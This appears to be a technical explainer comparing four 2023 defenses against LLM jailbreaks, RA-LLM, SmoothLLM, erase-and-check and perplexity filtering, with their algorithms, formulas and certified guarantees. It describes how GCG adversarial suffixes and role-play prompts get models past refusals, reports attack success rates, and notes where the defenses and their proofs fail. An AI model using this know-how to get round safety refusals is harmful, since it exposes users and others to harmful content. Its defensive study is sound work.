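# RA-LLM compared with SmoothLLM, erase-and-check and perplexity filtering

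## The jailbreaks of 2023 and the four defenses

RA-LLM, SmoothLLM, erase-and-check and perplexity filtering are defenses against jailbreaks, prompts that get a large language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Four research groups proposed them in September and October 2023, a few weeks after a paper showed that a computer search could produce jailbreaks. RA-LLM is short for "Robustly Aligned LLM", and the paper that introduced it calls the prompts it defends against "alignment-breaking attacks".

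The jailbreak literature uses "alignment" more narrowly than the broad sense of making AI systems act on human values. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) defines it as ensuring that a model does not generate harmful content. A model first learns from a large amount of internet text, much of it objectionable. Its developers then fine-tune it, often with human ratings of its answers, until it refuses harmful requests. It typically refuses with a stock reply such as "I'm sorry, but I can't do that", which *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild et al., 2023) calls a refusal message. Fine-tuning makes refusal more likely but does not remove the model's ability to produce the harmful answer.

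A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and all the text so far affects which token comes next. If an attacker can add text that makes the model more likely to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase than an apology, the model tends to go on to supply what the request asked for. Zou and colleagues describe the model as switching into a kind of "mode" once its reply has begun this way.

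### Gibberish suffixes and readable jailbreaks

Zou and colleagues' search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds an adversarial suffix to an unchanged harmful request. The suffix is 20 tokens long in their main experiments. GCG repeatedly tries swapping single tokens in the suffix and keeps the swap that most raises the probability that the model will begin its reply by agreeing to the request. The score doesn't measure readability, so the suffix is usually gibberish.

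Against Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with seven billion parameters, GCG found a working suffix for 99 of 100 harmful requests. A single suffix optimized on 25 requests also worked on 98% of 100 new ones, and a suffix made the same way for Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 84%. Suffixes found on open models also worked on commercial models whose internals the attackers could not see. With several suffixes to try on each request, Zou and colleagues got answers to 86.6% of harmful requests from GPT-3.5 and 46.9% from GPT-4, but only 2.1% from Claude 2.

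Natural-language jailbreaks are older and need no computation. Someone writes a role-play scenario in which the model plays a character without scruples, or simply tells it to start its answer with "Sure". The bare instruction succeeded only 5.7% of the time on GPT-3.5 in Zou and colleagues' tests, but elaborate scenarios can be much more effective. In *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM*, Cao, Cao and colleagues (2023) took the five prompts that users of jailbreakchat.com had voted most effective as of 12 September 2023 and combined each with 30 harmful requests. GPT-3.5, with no defense beyond its own alignment, answered 82% of the 150 resulting prompts. Researchers soon automated the writing of such jailbreaks. AutoDAN evolves a handwritten prompt with a genetic algorithm, and Tree of Attacks (TAP) uses a second language model to revise the prompt.

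Much of the comparison between the four defenses depends on the difference between GCG suffixes and role-play jailbreaks. A GCG suffix is a short block of nonsense attached to a plain request, while a role-play jailbreak is ordinary prose. One that Cao and colleagues print runs to more than 250 words before it reaches the request. A perplexity filter can't detect it by looking for gibberish, and an erase-and-check proof that covers 20 inserted tokens doesn't apply to a prompt that long.

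### Four proposals in five weeks

In early September 2023, Jain and colleagues at the University of Maryland and New York University posted a paper that tried standard defenses from computer vision on language models. The relevant one here is the perplexity filter, which rejects a prompt when a language model assigns its text too low a probability. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, by Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues at Harvard and Maryland, also appeared in early September and introduced erase-and-check. This defense deletes tokens from the prompt and rejects it if a safety filter, which is a separate classifier, flags the prompt or any of the shortened versions as harmful.

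Cao and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University followed on 18 September with RA-LLM, which gives the model copies of the prompt with random tokens removed and refuses the request if the model refuses too many of the copies. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) at the University of Pennsylvania introduced SmoothLLM on 5 October. It changes random characters in several copies of the prompt, takes a vote on whether the model's responses are jailbroken, and returns a response that agrees with the vote.

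Robey and colleagues call SmoothLLM the first algorithm designed to mitigate jailbreaking attacks. That claim is hard to sustain unless one sets aside Jain's and Kumar's papers from the previous month, which Robey and colleagues treat as concurrent work. The dates also need some care because the groups kept revising their papers. RA-LLM appeared in August 2024 at ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics (the ACL Anthology's author page, *Bochuan Cao*, lists it among the long papers), and its later text includes tests against TAP, an attack from December 2023. Robey and colleagues last revised SmoothLLM in June 2024. Erase-and-check appeared at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in 2024.

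Bochuan Cao, the RA-LLM paper's first author, is a doctoral candidate at Penn State's College of Information Sciences and Technology. His adviser there, assistant professor Jinghui Chen, is a co-author, as is Lu Lin. Bochuan Cao and Yuanpu Cao contributed equally to the paper.

None of the four defenses retrains the model it protects, though Kumar and colleagues do train a small separate classifier for one version of erase-and-check. Leaving the protected model unchanged is practical, since many customers can reach a commercial model only by sending it prompts. There is also some evidence that retraining did not work well at the time. The classic defense in computer vision is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks during training and teach the model to resist them. Jain and colleagues point out that a single GCG suffix can take hours to compute, even on several graphics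 processors, which makes this impractical at scale. They tried a substitute that took less compute, mixing harmful prompts written by people into the fine-tuning data of a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model. GCG still succeeded 95 to 96% of the time, hardly different from before. This result is weak evidence about how well adversarial training would work with real GCG suffixes, which the study did not test because generating them would have taken too much compute.

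All four defenses also work on the prompt. LLM Self Defense, from the same months, instead uses a language model to judge whether the response is harmful. Cao and colleagues object that models used this way are too quick to condemn harmless text that contains alarming words. RA-LLM and SmoothLLM also examine responses, but only to see how they change when the prompt changes.

### AdvBench and the two rates

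All four groups took harmful requests from AdvBench, a benchmark that Zou and colleagues built to test GCG. Half of it is 500 harmful strings, which an attacker must get the model to reproduce exactly. The other half, which matters more here, is 500 harmful behaviors, phrased as instructions, on themes such as cybercrime, threats, discrimination and misinformation. The attacker succeeds on these if the model makes any real attempt to comply.

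The usual yardstick is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts that the model answers instead of refusing. Robey and colleagues write it out for suffix attacks. Given *n* pairs of a harmful request $G_j$ and a suffix $S_j$,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{JB}\big(\mathrm{LLM}([G_j; S_j])\big),$$

where $[G_j; S_j]$ is the request followed by the suffix, LLM(·) is the model's response, and JB equals 1 if the response is a jailbreak and 0 if it is not.

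The result depends on JB, which the papers define differently. Zou and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt at the task, with a human judging where necessary. Cao and colleagues counted any meaningful response that lacked typical refusal text. Their rule is easy to automate, but it can count a useless or evasive answer as a successful attack.

The papers also start from different baselines, so their ASRs cannot be compared directly. Cao and colleagues tested on 150 AdvBench behaviors for which GCG had already found a working suffix, so their undefended models start with an ASR close to 100%. Jain and colleagues' undefended Vicuna starts at 79%. Kumar and colleagues needed no attacks for their main figure, because their proof lets them calculate it from how often the safety filter catches plain harmful requests.

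A model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero and be useless, so a defense needs a second score. Cao and colleagues use the benign answering rate (BAR), the share of harmless requests that the defended model still answers. They measured it on 150 questions chosen randomly from MS MARCO, a collection of real Bing queries. Most of these queries are presumably far from anything dangerous, so this is a fairly easy test. Harmless questions about poisons or explosives would be a harder one. The other groups tested for the same drawback on different material. Jain and colleagues used the general instructions of the AlpacaEval benchmark, Kumar and colleagues used safe prompts they generated themselves, and Robey and colleagues used four standard language benchmarks.

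### Why small changes can break an attack

RA-LLM, SmoothLLM and erase-and-check all alter the prompt, on the idea that an attack found by search will stop working when the prompt is changed. GCG selects one exact sequence of tokens because it scored well, and nothing in the search requires similar sequences to work too.

To measure how fragile the suffixes are, Robey and colleagues took suffixes that GCG had generated against Vicuna and Llama 2 and randomly altered 5, 10, 15 or 20% of the characters by inserting extra characters, replacing scattered ones, or overwriting one continuous patch. At nearly every setting the ASR fell by at least half, and altering 10% of the characters could bring it below 1%. The paper's main text attributes the drop below 1% to insertions and patches, but the caption of the same chart attributes it to scattered replacements.

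Robey and colleagues call this fragility previously unobserved. They may have been the first to measure it, but Cao and colleagues had already built RA-LLM on the same intuition, that adversarial prompts are sensitive to small perturbations. The experiment is also easier than a real defense's task because it alters only the suffix. In deployment, the presence and location of a suffix are unknown, so the defense has to perturb the entire prompt, even when the prompt is benign.

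Erase-and-check depends less on the fragility of the adversarial suffix than RA-LLM and SmoothLLM do. In its basic form, it deletes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, so if the suffix is short enough, one of the shortened versions is the original harmful request alone, no matter how robust the suffix is.

Jain and colleagues tested two more defenses from this family. The first was paraphrasing, in which ChatGPT rewrote each prompt before the protected model received it. This usually removed the suffix. On Vicuna-7B, the ASR dropped from 0.79 to 0.05, the same rate as with no suffix. On Guanaco-7B, another open chat model, it dropped from 0.96 to 0.33, compared with 0.31 with no suffix. On Alpaca-7B, it dropped only from 0.96 to 0.88, because Alpaca answered 95% of harmful requests even without a suffix. Paraphrasing, like RA-LLM, therefore relies on the protected model's own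 refusals. It also made ordinary answers worse, lowering AlpacaEval performance by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco.

The second was retokenization, a milder intervention that keeps every letter of the prompt and changes only how the software splits the text into tokens. "Studying", for instance, might reach the model as "study" and "ing". Jain and colleagues reasoned that a suffix probably depends on one particular combination of tokens, so splitting the text differently should disrupt it. At the best setting, the ASR on Vicuna fell only from 0.79 to 0.52, and on a third model, Falcon-7B-Instruct, it rose slightly, from 0.70 to 0.78. Retokenization also raised the share of plain harmful requests that Vicuna answered from 6% to 11%.

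That 0.52 is hard to reconcile with the figure of under 1% that Robey and colleagues obtained by altering a tenth of the characters. Jain and colleagues had optimized their suffixes against Vicuna and Guanaco together, which may have made the suffixes more robust. The kind of change probably matters too, since a suffix that fails when characters are altered can apparently still work when it is split into different tokens.

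## How each defense decides whether to answer

An example attack prompt consists of a 20-token harmful request followed by a 20-token GCG suffix. The whole prompt has 168 characters and the suffix has 96, the average lengths Robey and colleagues give for their attacks on Llama 2. The undefended model refuses the request alone but answers it when the suffix is added.

### RA-LLM

RA-LLM first gives the model the unchanged prompt. A function that Cao and colleagues call the alignment check (AC) then searches the response for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can not". It returns Fail if it finds one, meaning that the model refused, and Pass if it doesn't. After a Fail, RA-LLM stops and the user gets a refusal. RA-LLM can therefore add refusals but can't remove any that the model already makes.

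In the example the suffix works, the check returns Pass, and RA-LLM holds the answer back while it makes *n* = 20 copies of the prompt. From each copy it deletes a random share *p* = 0.3 of the tokens, so 12 of the 40 go and 28 stay, in their original order. The model responds to every copy but writes at most 10 tokens each time, because refusals usually show at the very start. Writing *f* for the model, *x* for the prompt and $[x]_{r_i}$ for the *i*-th shortened copy, RA-LLM rejects the request if

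$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{\mathrm{AC}(f([x]_{r_i})) = \text{Fail}\} > t,$$

with *t* = 0.2 by default. Otherwise the user receives $f(x)$, the answer to the intact prompt.

The left-hand side estimates the probability that the model refuses a randomly shortened copy. Calculating it exactly would mean trying all of the roughly 5.6 billion ways to delete 12 tokens from 40.

Each copy loses 12 tokens, on average six from the suffix and six from the request. At least eight of the suffix's 20 tokens always remain, so RA-LLM depends on the damaged suffix no longer working while enough of the request survives for the model to recognize it. This doesn't happen in every copy. For each of two GCG attacks, Cao and colleagues print one shortened copy that the model refused and another that it answered.

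With a threshold of zero, a single refusal would be enough to reject an attack, but RA-LLM would also reject more harmless questions, because deletion damages those too. Cao and colleagues give the example of "Do you like apples?", which can become "Do you apples?". The model may reply that it can't answer such an unclear question, and AC, which only matches phrases, counts this as a refusal. If each copy of a harmless question independently had a 5% chance of drawing such a reply, RA-LLM would reject the question 64% of the time with *t* = 0 and about 0.3% of the time with *t* = 0.2.

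That last figure assumes that RA-LLM needs five refusals out of 20 to reject a prompt, because Algorithm 1 in the paper requires "more than 20%". In the appendix on running time, however, RA-LLM stops and rejects the prompt at the fourth refusal. If each copy of an attack has a 30% chance of drawing a refusal, RA-LLM rejects the attack 76% of the time under the five-refusal rule and 89% under the four-refusal rule. For the harmless question above, the rejection rate rises from 0.3% to 1.6%. Under either rule, stopping early doesn't change the decision, because RA-LLM stops only when the remaining copies can't affect it.

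Cao and colleagues also propose that developers train a model to begin every safety refusal with a special token that it uses for nothing else. RA-LLM would then need only the first token of each response, and it would no longer count confused responses as refusals. They left this for future work, and RA-LLM would lose the advantage of not requiring retraining.

### SmoothLLM

SmoothLLM makes *N* copies of the prompt and alters *q*% of the characters, rather than tokens, in each. It does this in one of three ways, none of which deletes characters. At *q* = 10, it alters 16 of the example's 168 characters per copy.

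A swap replaces 16 randomly chosen characters with random ones from a set of 100 printable characters, and on average about nine of the 16 fall in the suffix. An insertion adds 16 random characters at scattered points, which lengthens the prompt to 184 characters. A patch overwrites 16 consecutive characters. It lies entirely within the request in 57 of its 153 possible positions, so about 37% of patched copies leave the suffix untouched, which almost never happens with swaps.

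Robey and colleagues tried many values of *N* and *q* but recommend no single pair. Their released code defaults to ten copies, a 10% perturbation rate and swaps. It alters only the user's text, not the surrounding system instructions.

The model writes a response to every copy, and a judge, the function JB from the ASR formula, labels each response. If $y_j$ is the label for the *j*-th copy, 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise, SmoothLLM then takes the vote

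$$V = \mathbb{1}\{y_1 + y_2 + \dots + y_N > \gamma N\},$$

with γ normally set to 1/2. It picks at random one of the responses whose label agrees with *V* and returns it. Suppose that in the example seven copies draw refusals and three draw harmful answers. Then *V* = 0, and the user gets one of the seven refusals. A five-five tie also gives *V* = 0.

SmoothLLM has no separate step that rejects a prompt. If most copies draw harmful answers, it returns a harmful answer.

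The judge varies with the attack. For GCG, Robey and colleagues use the phrase list from the original attack code and count any response without a listed phrase as a jailbreak. For PAIR, an automated method that produces readable jailbreaks, they use Llama Guard, a safety classifier. For two later attacks, they use GPT-4.

The judge wrongly labels a normal answer to a harmless question as a jailbreak, because the answer contains no apology from the phrase list. If most copies draw normal answers, *V* = 1 and SmoothLLM returns one of those answers, so the user still gets the right result.

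In the released code, the same phrase-list test labels the copies and scores the final response. That response always agrees with the vote, so the measured ASR is the share of attacks for which *V* = 1. If the test mislabels a response, the scoring repeats the error.

Robey and colleagues found that when they altered 20% of the characters in a prompt, Llama 2 sometimes replied that the text was a series of unrelated words and symbols. The judge wrongly counted this reply as a jailbreak because it contained none of the listed refusal phrases. RA-LLM's phrase matching has the same weakness. It counts a confused reply as a refusal if the reply happens to include an apology, and as a real answer otherwise.

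Even when the vote is correct, the user receives an answer to a garbled version of the question. Robey and colleagues therefore tried a variant that returns LLM(*P*), the model's response to the unaltered prompt, if *V* = 0. The variant raises γ to (*N* − 1)/*N*, so *V* = 1 only if the judge labels all *N* responses jailbreaks.

For a harmless question, the rule works if the judge assesses content. The responses are safe, so *V* = 0 and the user gets the answer to the original question. For an attack, the rule as printed looks wrong, because an attack that works on the undefended model also works on the defended one. If the model refuses seven of ten copies, *V* is again 0, and the rule returns the response to the original attack prompt, which is the harmful answer the defense should have stopped. If all ten copies produce harmful answers, the user gets one of those.

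This procedure can't have produced the published results. Robey and colleagues report that no GCG attacks on Vicuna succeeded against the variant, compared with 58% against the undefended model. The released code contains only the ordinary majority vote, so it doesn't show how the variant worked. Perhaps the variant returned a refusal when the model refused copies of the prompt, and returned the original answer otherwise. That would make it very similar to RA-LLM, but this is a guess.

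### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check decides whether to reject a prompt before it reaches the protected model. Its basic form, suffix mode, deletes up to *d* tokens from the end. With *d* = 20, the safety filter checks 21 versions of the example prompt, from the full text down to the harmful request alone, and erase-and-check rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

Kumar and colleagues built two versions of the filter. The first asks Llama 2 to classify the text and flags the text unless the reply contains a phrase such as "Not harmful". An unclear reply therefore counts against the prompt, whereas in RA-LLM a reply without a refusal phrase counts in the prompt's favor.

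The second filter is DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model that Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned on AdvBench's harmful prompts and on safe prompts they generated. They also trained it on shortened versions of the safe prompts, labeled "safe", because removing words can make a harmless question look harmful. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" without its last word becomes "How do I kill a Python". A false alarm on any version is enough to reject a harmless prompt. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts. The errors are probably not independent, because versions of one prompt resemble each other, but the filter still has to be very accurate.

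Suffix mode assumes that the adversarial text comes at the end. Kumar and colleagues define two broader modes, which require many more checks:

- In insertion mode, the adversarial text is one unbroken block anywhere in the prompt. Erase-and-check deletes every possible block of up to *d* tokens, which makes 610 shortened versions of the example with *d* = 20. A further extension covers *k* separate blocks, and the number of versions then grows roughly as $(nd)^k$ for a prompt of *n* tokens.
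- In infusion mode, the adversarial tokens can be scattered anywhere among the original ones. Erase-and-check deletes every possible set of up to *d* tokens. For the example, that means about 619 billion versions.

Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that needed infusion mode. They included it to show that erase-and-check could handle such an attack if one appeared.

Erase-and-check also has a sampled version, RandEC, which reduces the number of checks by running the filter on only a random subset of the shortened prompts. RandEC still rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them, but it has no certificate, because the sample may miss the shortened prompt that contains only the original request. RandEC detected more than 90% of GCG attacks while checking 30% of the shortened prompts. In the example, it would check six of the 20, and the original request alone would be among them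 only 30% of the time. The higher detection rate suggests that the filter also recognizes a harmful request with part of the suffix still attached or a few of its own words missing.

Two other versions of erase-and-check, GreedyEC and GradEC, search for a deletion that lets the filter detect a harmful prompt, instead of sampling deletions. GreedyEC repeatedly erases the token whose removal most raises the DistilBERT filter's score for "harmful". GradEC chooses what to erase using the filter's gradients, which indicate how its score would respond to small changes.

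### The perplexity filter

The perplexity filter of Jain and colleagues doesn't alter the prompt or ask whether the request is harmful, only whether the text is too improbable. A prompt *X* of |*X*| tokens passes if

$$-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_{0:i-1}) < T,$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{0:i-1})$ is the probability that the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the perplexity. Jain and colleagues call this a self-perplexity filter, since the protected model can supply the probabilities itself without writing a response.

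The perplexity filter rejects a prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold *T*, set at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench prompt without a suffix. Every plain AdvBench request therefore passes, and the protected model has to refuse it without the filter's help. The threshold depends on one collection of short English instructions, and harmless prompts in an unusual format can exceed it. When Robey and colleagues ran the filter for comparison, they took the maximum from JBB-Behaviors instead.

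Because the filter averages over the whole prompt, a prompt with an improbable passage can pass if the rest of its text is ordinary. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tokens of the example's request average 3 on this scale and those of the suffix average 9. The whole prompt averages 6, so it would pass a threshold of 6.5. Jain and colleagues' windowed version divides the prompt into blocks of 10 tokens and rejects it if any block exceeds the threshold. The example has four blocks, which score 3, 3, 9 and 9. The windowed threshold is the highest value of any block in AdvBench, so it is at least as high as the ordinary one, but a threshold of 8, for instance, would still catch both blocks of the suffix. Real GCG suffixes are usually improbable enough for either version to catch them.

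Jain and colleagues suggest passing flagged prompts to another defense, such as paraphrasing, instead of refusing them, so that a false alarm makes the answer somewhat worse rather than blocking it.

### The four designs compared

| Defense | What it alters | What judges | How the verdicts combine | What the user gets if the prompt passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-LLM | Deletes 30% of tokens at random in 20 copies | The protected model, through its refusals | Rejects if the model refuses the original or more than 20% of copies | The answer to the original prompt |
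| SmoothLLM | Changes or adds *q*% of characters in *N* copies | A phrase list, a classifier or another language model, applied to responses | Majority vote | The response to one altered copy |
| Erase-and-check, suffix mode | Deletes the last 1 to *d* tokens | A separate safety filter, applied to prompts | Rejects if the filter flags any version | The answer to the original prompt |
| Perplexity filter | Nothing | A language model's token probabilities | Rejects if the prompt, or any 10-token block, exceeds the threshold | The answer to the original prompt |

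RA-LLM and SmoothLLM rely on the protected model's refusals, so neither can help a model that answers everything. Erase-and-check can, because it uses a separate filter to check whether a prompt is harmful. The perplexity filter would block harmful requests with gibberish suffixes but not the same requests without them, which is little help if the model answers those anyway.

Cao and colleagues see an advantage in relying on the model's refusals. A filter for "harmful" prompts covers only what its training or instructions define as harmful, while RA-LLM covers anything the model has learned to refuse, such as requests that violate someone's privacy. But RA-LLM also misses harmful requests that the model has not learned to refuse.

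RA-LLM's deletions most closely resemble those of erase-and-check's infusion mode. If *d* were 12, infusion mode would check every version of the example with up to 12 tokens removed, from any positions. RA-LLM randomly samples 20 of the 5.6 billion versions with exactly 12 tokens removed. It uses the model's own refusals as the filter and rejects the prompt only if more than 20% of the sample fails, whereas erase-and-check rejects it if even one version fails.

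With *d* = 20, infusion mode is certain to check the bare request, because it tries erasing every set of 20 tokens and one of those sets is the suffix. RA-LLM samples its deletions, so even if it deleted 20 tokens from each of its 20 copies, the chance that any copy would be the bare request is about one in seven billion. Its refusals have to come from copies that still contain pieces of the suffix. The model sometimes also refuses damaged harmless questions, so RA-LLM counts refusals and can't reject a prompt because of a single one.

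## What each guarantee says and what it assumes

A certificate is a proof that a defense holds against every attack of a stated kind and size, if its assumptions are true. Unlike a test, it covers attacks nobody has invented yet. Kumar and colleagues gave one for erase-and-check, Robey and colleagues for SmoothLLM, and Cao and colleagues for RA-LLM.

The proofs differ mainly in how they treat an adversarial suffix that has lost some of its text. SmoothLLM's proof assumes that a sufficiently damaged suffix never works. RA-LLM's proof allows that a single surviving token might always work. Erase-and-check's proof makes no assumption about whether a damaged suffix works.

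### Erase-and-check

Let *P* be a harmful request drawn from a collection $\mathcal{H}$, and *S* a suffix of |*S*| tokens. *F* equals 1 if the safety filter flags a text, and EC equals 1 if erase-and-check rejects a prompt. Theorem 1 of Kumar's paper is

$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{H}}[\mathrm{EC}(P+S)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{H}}[F(P)] \quad \text{whenever } |S|\le d.$$

In words, erase-and-check catches harmful requests with suffixes at least as often as the filter catches the same requests without them.

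The guarantee holds because, if the suffix has at most *d* tokens, one of the shortened versions that erase-and-check tests is *P* itself. If the filter flags *P*, erase-and-check rejects the whole prompt, however the filter labels the other versions. If the filter's answers vary from run to run, the probability that erase-and-check rejects the prompt is at least the probability that the filter flags *P*.

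How the attacker found the suffix doesn't matter. A suffix optimized against the filter may get the full prompt past it, but the filter also checks the request without the suffix.

The theorem therefore makes it possible to certify detection against every possible suffix by testing the filter on plain requests. The Llama 2 filter flagged 92% of AdvBench's 520 harmful prompts. Kumar and colleagues estimated this rate from 60,000 random draws because the filter's answers vary. The DistilBERT filter flagged all 120 prompts they tested it on. These are also the certified detection rates for every *d*. They carry over to insertion and infusion modes because one of the shortened versions is again the original request.

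The 100% score is limited evidence because Kumar and colleagues used the other 400 AdvBench prompts to train and validate the DistilBERT filter, so it had already seen many similar requests. Even for such requests, a perfect score on 120 prompts is statistically compatible with a miss rate of up to about 2.5%. The theorem holds for any collection of harmful requests, but the filter's detection rate has to be measured separately for each one.

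The guarantee also covers only suffixes of up to *d* tokens. With *d* = 20, it doesn't cover a suffix of 21 tokens, although the filter may still catch one. Raising *d* doesn't change the certified rate, but it adds checks, which produce more false alarms.

The guarantee also requires the attack prompt to contain the original request word for word. If the attacker rewords the request, deleting parts of the prompt cannot restore the original. Kumar and colleagues leave certificates for altered requests to future work.

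Some role-play jailbreaks contain the request unchanged, so only their length keeps the guarantee from covering them. If 350 tokens of role-play came before a 20-token request, insertion mode with *d* = 350 would cover the attack in principle, but it would have to check about 68,000 shortened versions. Other jailbreaks spread the harmful meaning through the whole text. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, define "semantic" jailbreaks as fluent prompts with no compact part whose removal would neutralize them. Theorem 1 doesn't apply to these at any *d*.

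### Why one flag is enough

Most earlier certificates of this type came from randomized smoothing, a computer vision technique that runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority label. SmoothLLM is based on the same idea. To compare smoothing with erase-and-check, Kumar and colleagues built a smoothing version of their defense. This version deletes tokens from the end in the same way but rejects the prompt only if the filter flags most of the resulting versions.

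They proved that this version can't certify a suffix longer than

$$\min\left(h-1,\ \lfloor d/2\rfloor\right)$$

tokens, where *h* is the number of versions of the plain request that the filter flags. A suffix of |*S*| tokens creates |*S*| new versions that still contain some or all of it. In the worst case the filter passes all of these, and once they make up half of the total, the majority is no longer safe. With *d* = 20, the limit is 10 tokens, compared with 20 for erase-and-check.

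The *h* − 1 term can lower the limit further, because deleting the end of a plain request soon leaves a harmless fragment. If the filter recognized a 20-token request as harmful only while at least 15 tokens remained, it would flag six versions, so the limit would be five tokens. When Kumar and colleagues calculated the limit for 50 AdvBench prompts, smoothing certified far fewer of them than erase-and-check at any useful suffix length.

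Erase-and-check does better because it protects only the "harmful" label. A majority vote guards against changes from "harmful" to "safe" and from "safe" to "harmful". An attacker has little reason to make a harmless prompt look harmful, so erase-and-check gives up the second protection and labels a prompt harmful after a single flag. Kumar and colleagues designed the smoothing procedure used in this comparison, and that procedure's limit doesn't apply directly to SmoothLLM, which changes characters and judges responses.

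### SmoothLLM

Robey and colleagues call a suffix *k*-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever at least *k* of the suffix's characters differ from the original and succeeds whenever fewer do.

Under this assumption, the chance that SmoothLLM stops an attack is a matter of counting. Suppose that the prompt has *m* characters, of which $m_S$ are in the suffix, and that SmoothLLM swaps *a* of them in each copy. A copy defeats the attack with probability

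$$\alpha=\sum_{i=k}^{\min(a,m_S)}\frac{\binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{a-i}}{\binom{m}{a}}\;\beta_i .$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly *i* of the swaps fall in the suffix. The factor $\beta_i$ is the probability that at least *k* of those *i* swaps really change the character, since a random replacement from 100 characters matches the original 1% of the time. With *N* copies, SmoothLLM succeeds if at least half of them defeat the attack:

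$$\Pr[\text{success}]=\sum_{r\ge N/2}\binom{N}{r}\,\alpha^{r}(1-\alpha)^{N-r},$$

where *r* is the number of copies that defeat it.

The first formula uses $\binom{m_S}{i}$ where Robey and colleagues misprint the count as $\binom{a}{i}$. As printed, their formula would put α below 0.00002 for the example prompt at *q* = 10%, whatever the value of *k*. That contradicts the strong guarantees they report, so they probably calculated with the right count.

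For the example's 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix, the corrected formulas give the results below. They assume ten copies, with 16 swaps in each at *q* = 10% and eight at *q* = 5%, and use the three values of *k* that Robey and colleagues consider:

| *k* | One copy, *q* = 5% | Vote, *q* = 5% | One copy, *q* = 10% | Vote, *q* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.987 | over 99.99% | over 0.999 | over 99.99% |
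| 5 | 0.51 | 66% | 0.992 | over 99.99% |
| 8 | 0.009 | about 2 in 100 million | 0.795 | 99.3% |

For *k* = 8, halving *q* takes the defense from almost certain to succeed to almost certain to fail. It leaves only eight swaps, so a copy defeats the attack only if all eight land in the suffix and change a character. The vote amplifies whichever outcome is more likely in a single copy, so when α is well below one half, as it is here, adding copies lowers the chance of success.

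Patches behave differently because a patch tends to either hit the suffix with most of its characters or miss it. For *k* = 8, the corresponding formula for patches gives a 65% chance of success at *q* = 5%, which is much better than swaps, and 80% at *q* = 10%, which is worse.

All of these figures depend on *k*, which an operator can't observe for an incoming prompt and which presumably varies between suffixes. In tests, altering 5% of the characters roughly halved GCG's success rate, which would be almost impossible if every suffix had *k* = 8.

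Robey and colleagues describe *k*-instability as a simplifying assumption, and it simplifies in at least two ways. A real suffix has no exact number of changes at which it stops working. The definition also keeps the harmful request intact while the suffix changes, whereas SmoothLLM alters both. The proof assumes that changes to the request have no effect, although they could make the request harder for the model to recognize and refuse.

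Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption by altering increasing numbers of characters in attacks on Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rate fell steeply over the first few changes and then leveled off above zero. For GCG suffixes with swapped characters on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

$$\mathrm{ASR}(i)\approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376\,i}+0.013,$$

where *i* is the number of characters changed. At eight changes the curve gives 2.8%, and it never falls below 1.3%. Success rates for PAIR, which writes readable jailbreaks, fell more slowly and leveled off higher.

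Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore propose a weaker assumption, (*k*, ε)-instability, under which the altered prompt still jailbreaks the model with probability at most ε once at least *k* characters of the suffix have changed. Because this definition refers to the whole altered prompt, it also allows for damage to the request. With *k* = 8 and ε = 0.05, the example's per-copy figure at *q* = 10% falls from 0.795 to 0.755, and the vote blocks the attack at least 98.2% of the time. Their published bound is slightly higher, 0.77 per copy and 98.7% for the vote, because it ignores replacements that match the original character.

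This is a clear improvement, but ε is harder to estimate than the paper suggests. The definition concerns a single suffix, while the fitted curve is an average over many. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix still works after 5% of the alterations, in which case voting works well, or that 5% of the suffixes still work after all of them, in which case no number of copies would stop those attacks. The curve starts at only about 31% with no characters changed, so many of the suffixes apparently never worked on Llama 2. Including them makes the working ones look more fragile than they are.

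Neither assumption helps much against natural-language jailbreaks. A role-play scenario keeps its meaning after a few typing errors, so *k* would exceed the number of characters that SmoothLLM changes. Pratap and colleagues point out that the certificate gives no guarantee in that case.

### RA-LLM

Theorem 3.1 of Cao and colleagues covers an unbroken block of adversarial tokens anywhere in the prompt, not only at the end. The harmful request has *N* tokens, and the attacker adds *M*. As before, *p* is the share of tokens deleted and *t* is the refusal threshold.

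The theorem compares the attack with a padded request, in which meaningless padding tokens take the place of the adversarial ones. RA-LLM will reject the attack, given enough random copies, if two conditions hold:

$$N\ge\frac{M(1-p)}{p}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_j \Pr[\text{the model refuses a shortened padded request}]>t+c,$$

where *j* is the position of the added block and

$$c=1-\binom{N}{L}\Big/\binom{N+M}{L}$$

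is the probability that at least one added token is among the $L=(N+M)(1-p)$ tokens that a copy keeps.

The first condition ensures that RA-LLM deletes at least *M* tokens, so that a copy can lose the whole block. The second comes from comparing the attack with the padded request. When all the added tokens are deleted, the two shortened prompts are identical, so the model is equally likely to refuse either. For the remaining copies, a share *c* of the total, the proof assumes the worst case, in which the model always refuses the padded request and never refuses the attack. The two refusal rates can therefore differ by at most *c*. If the model refuses the padded request more than *t* + *c* of the time, it refuses the attack more than *t* of the time.

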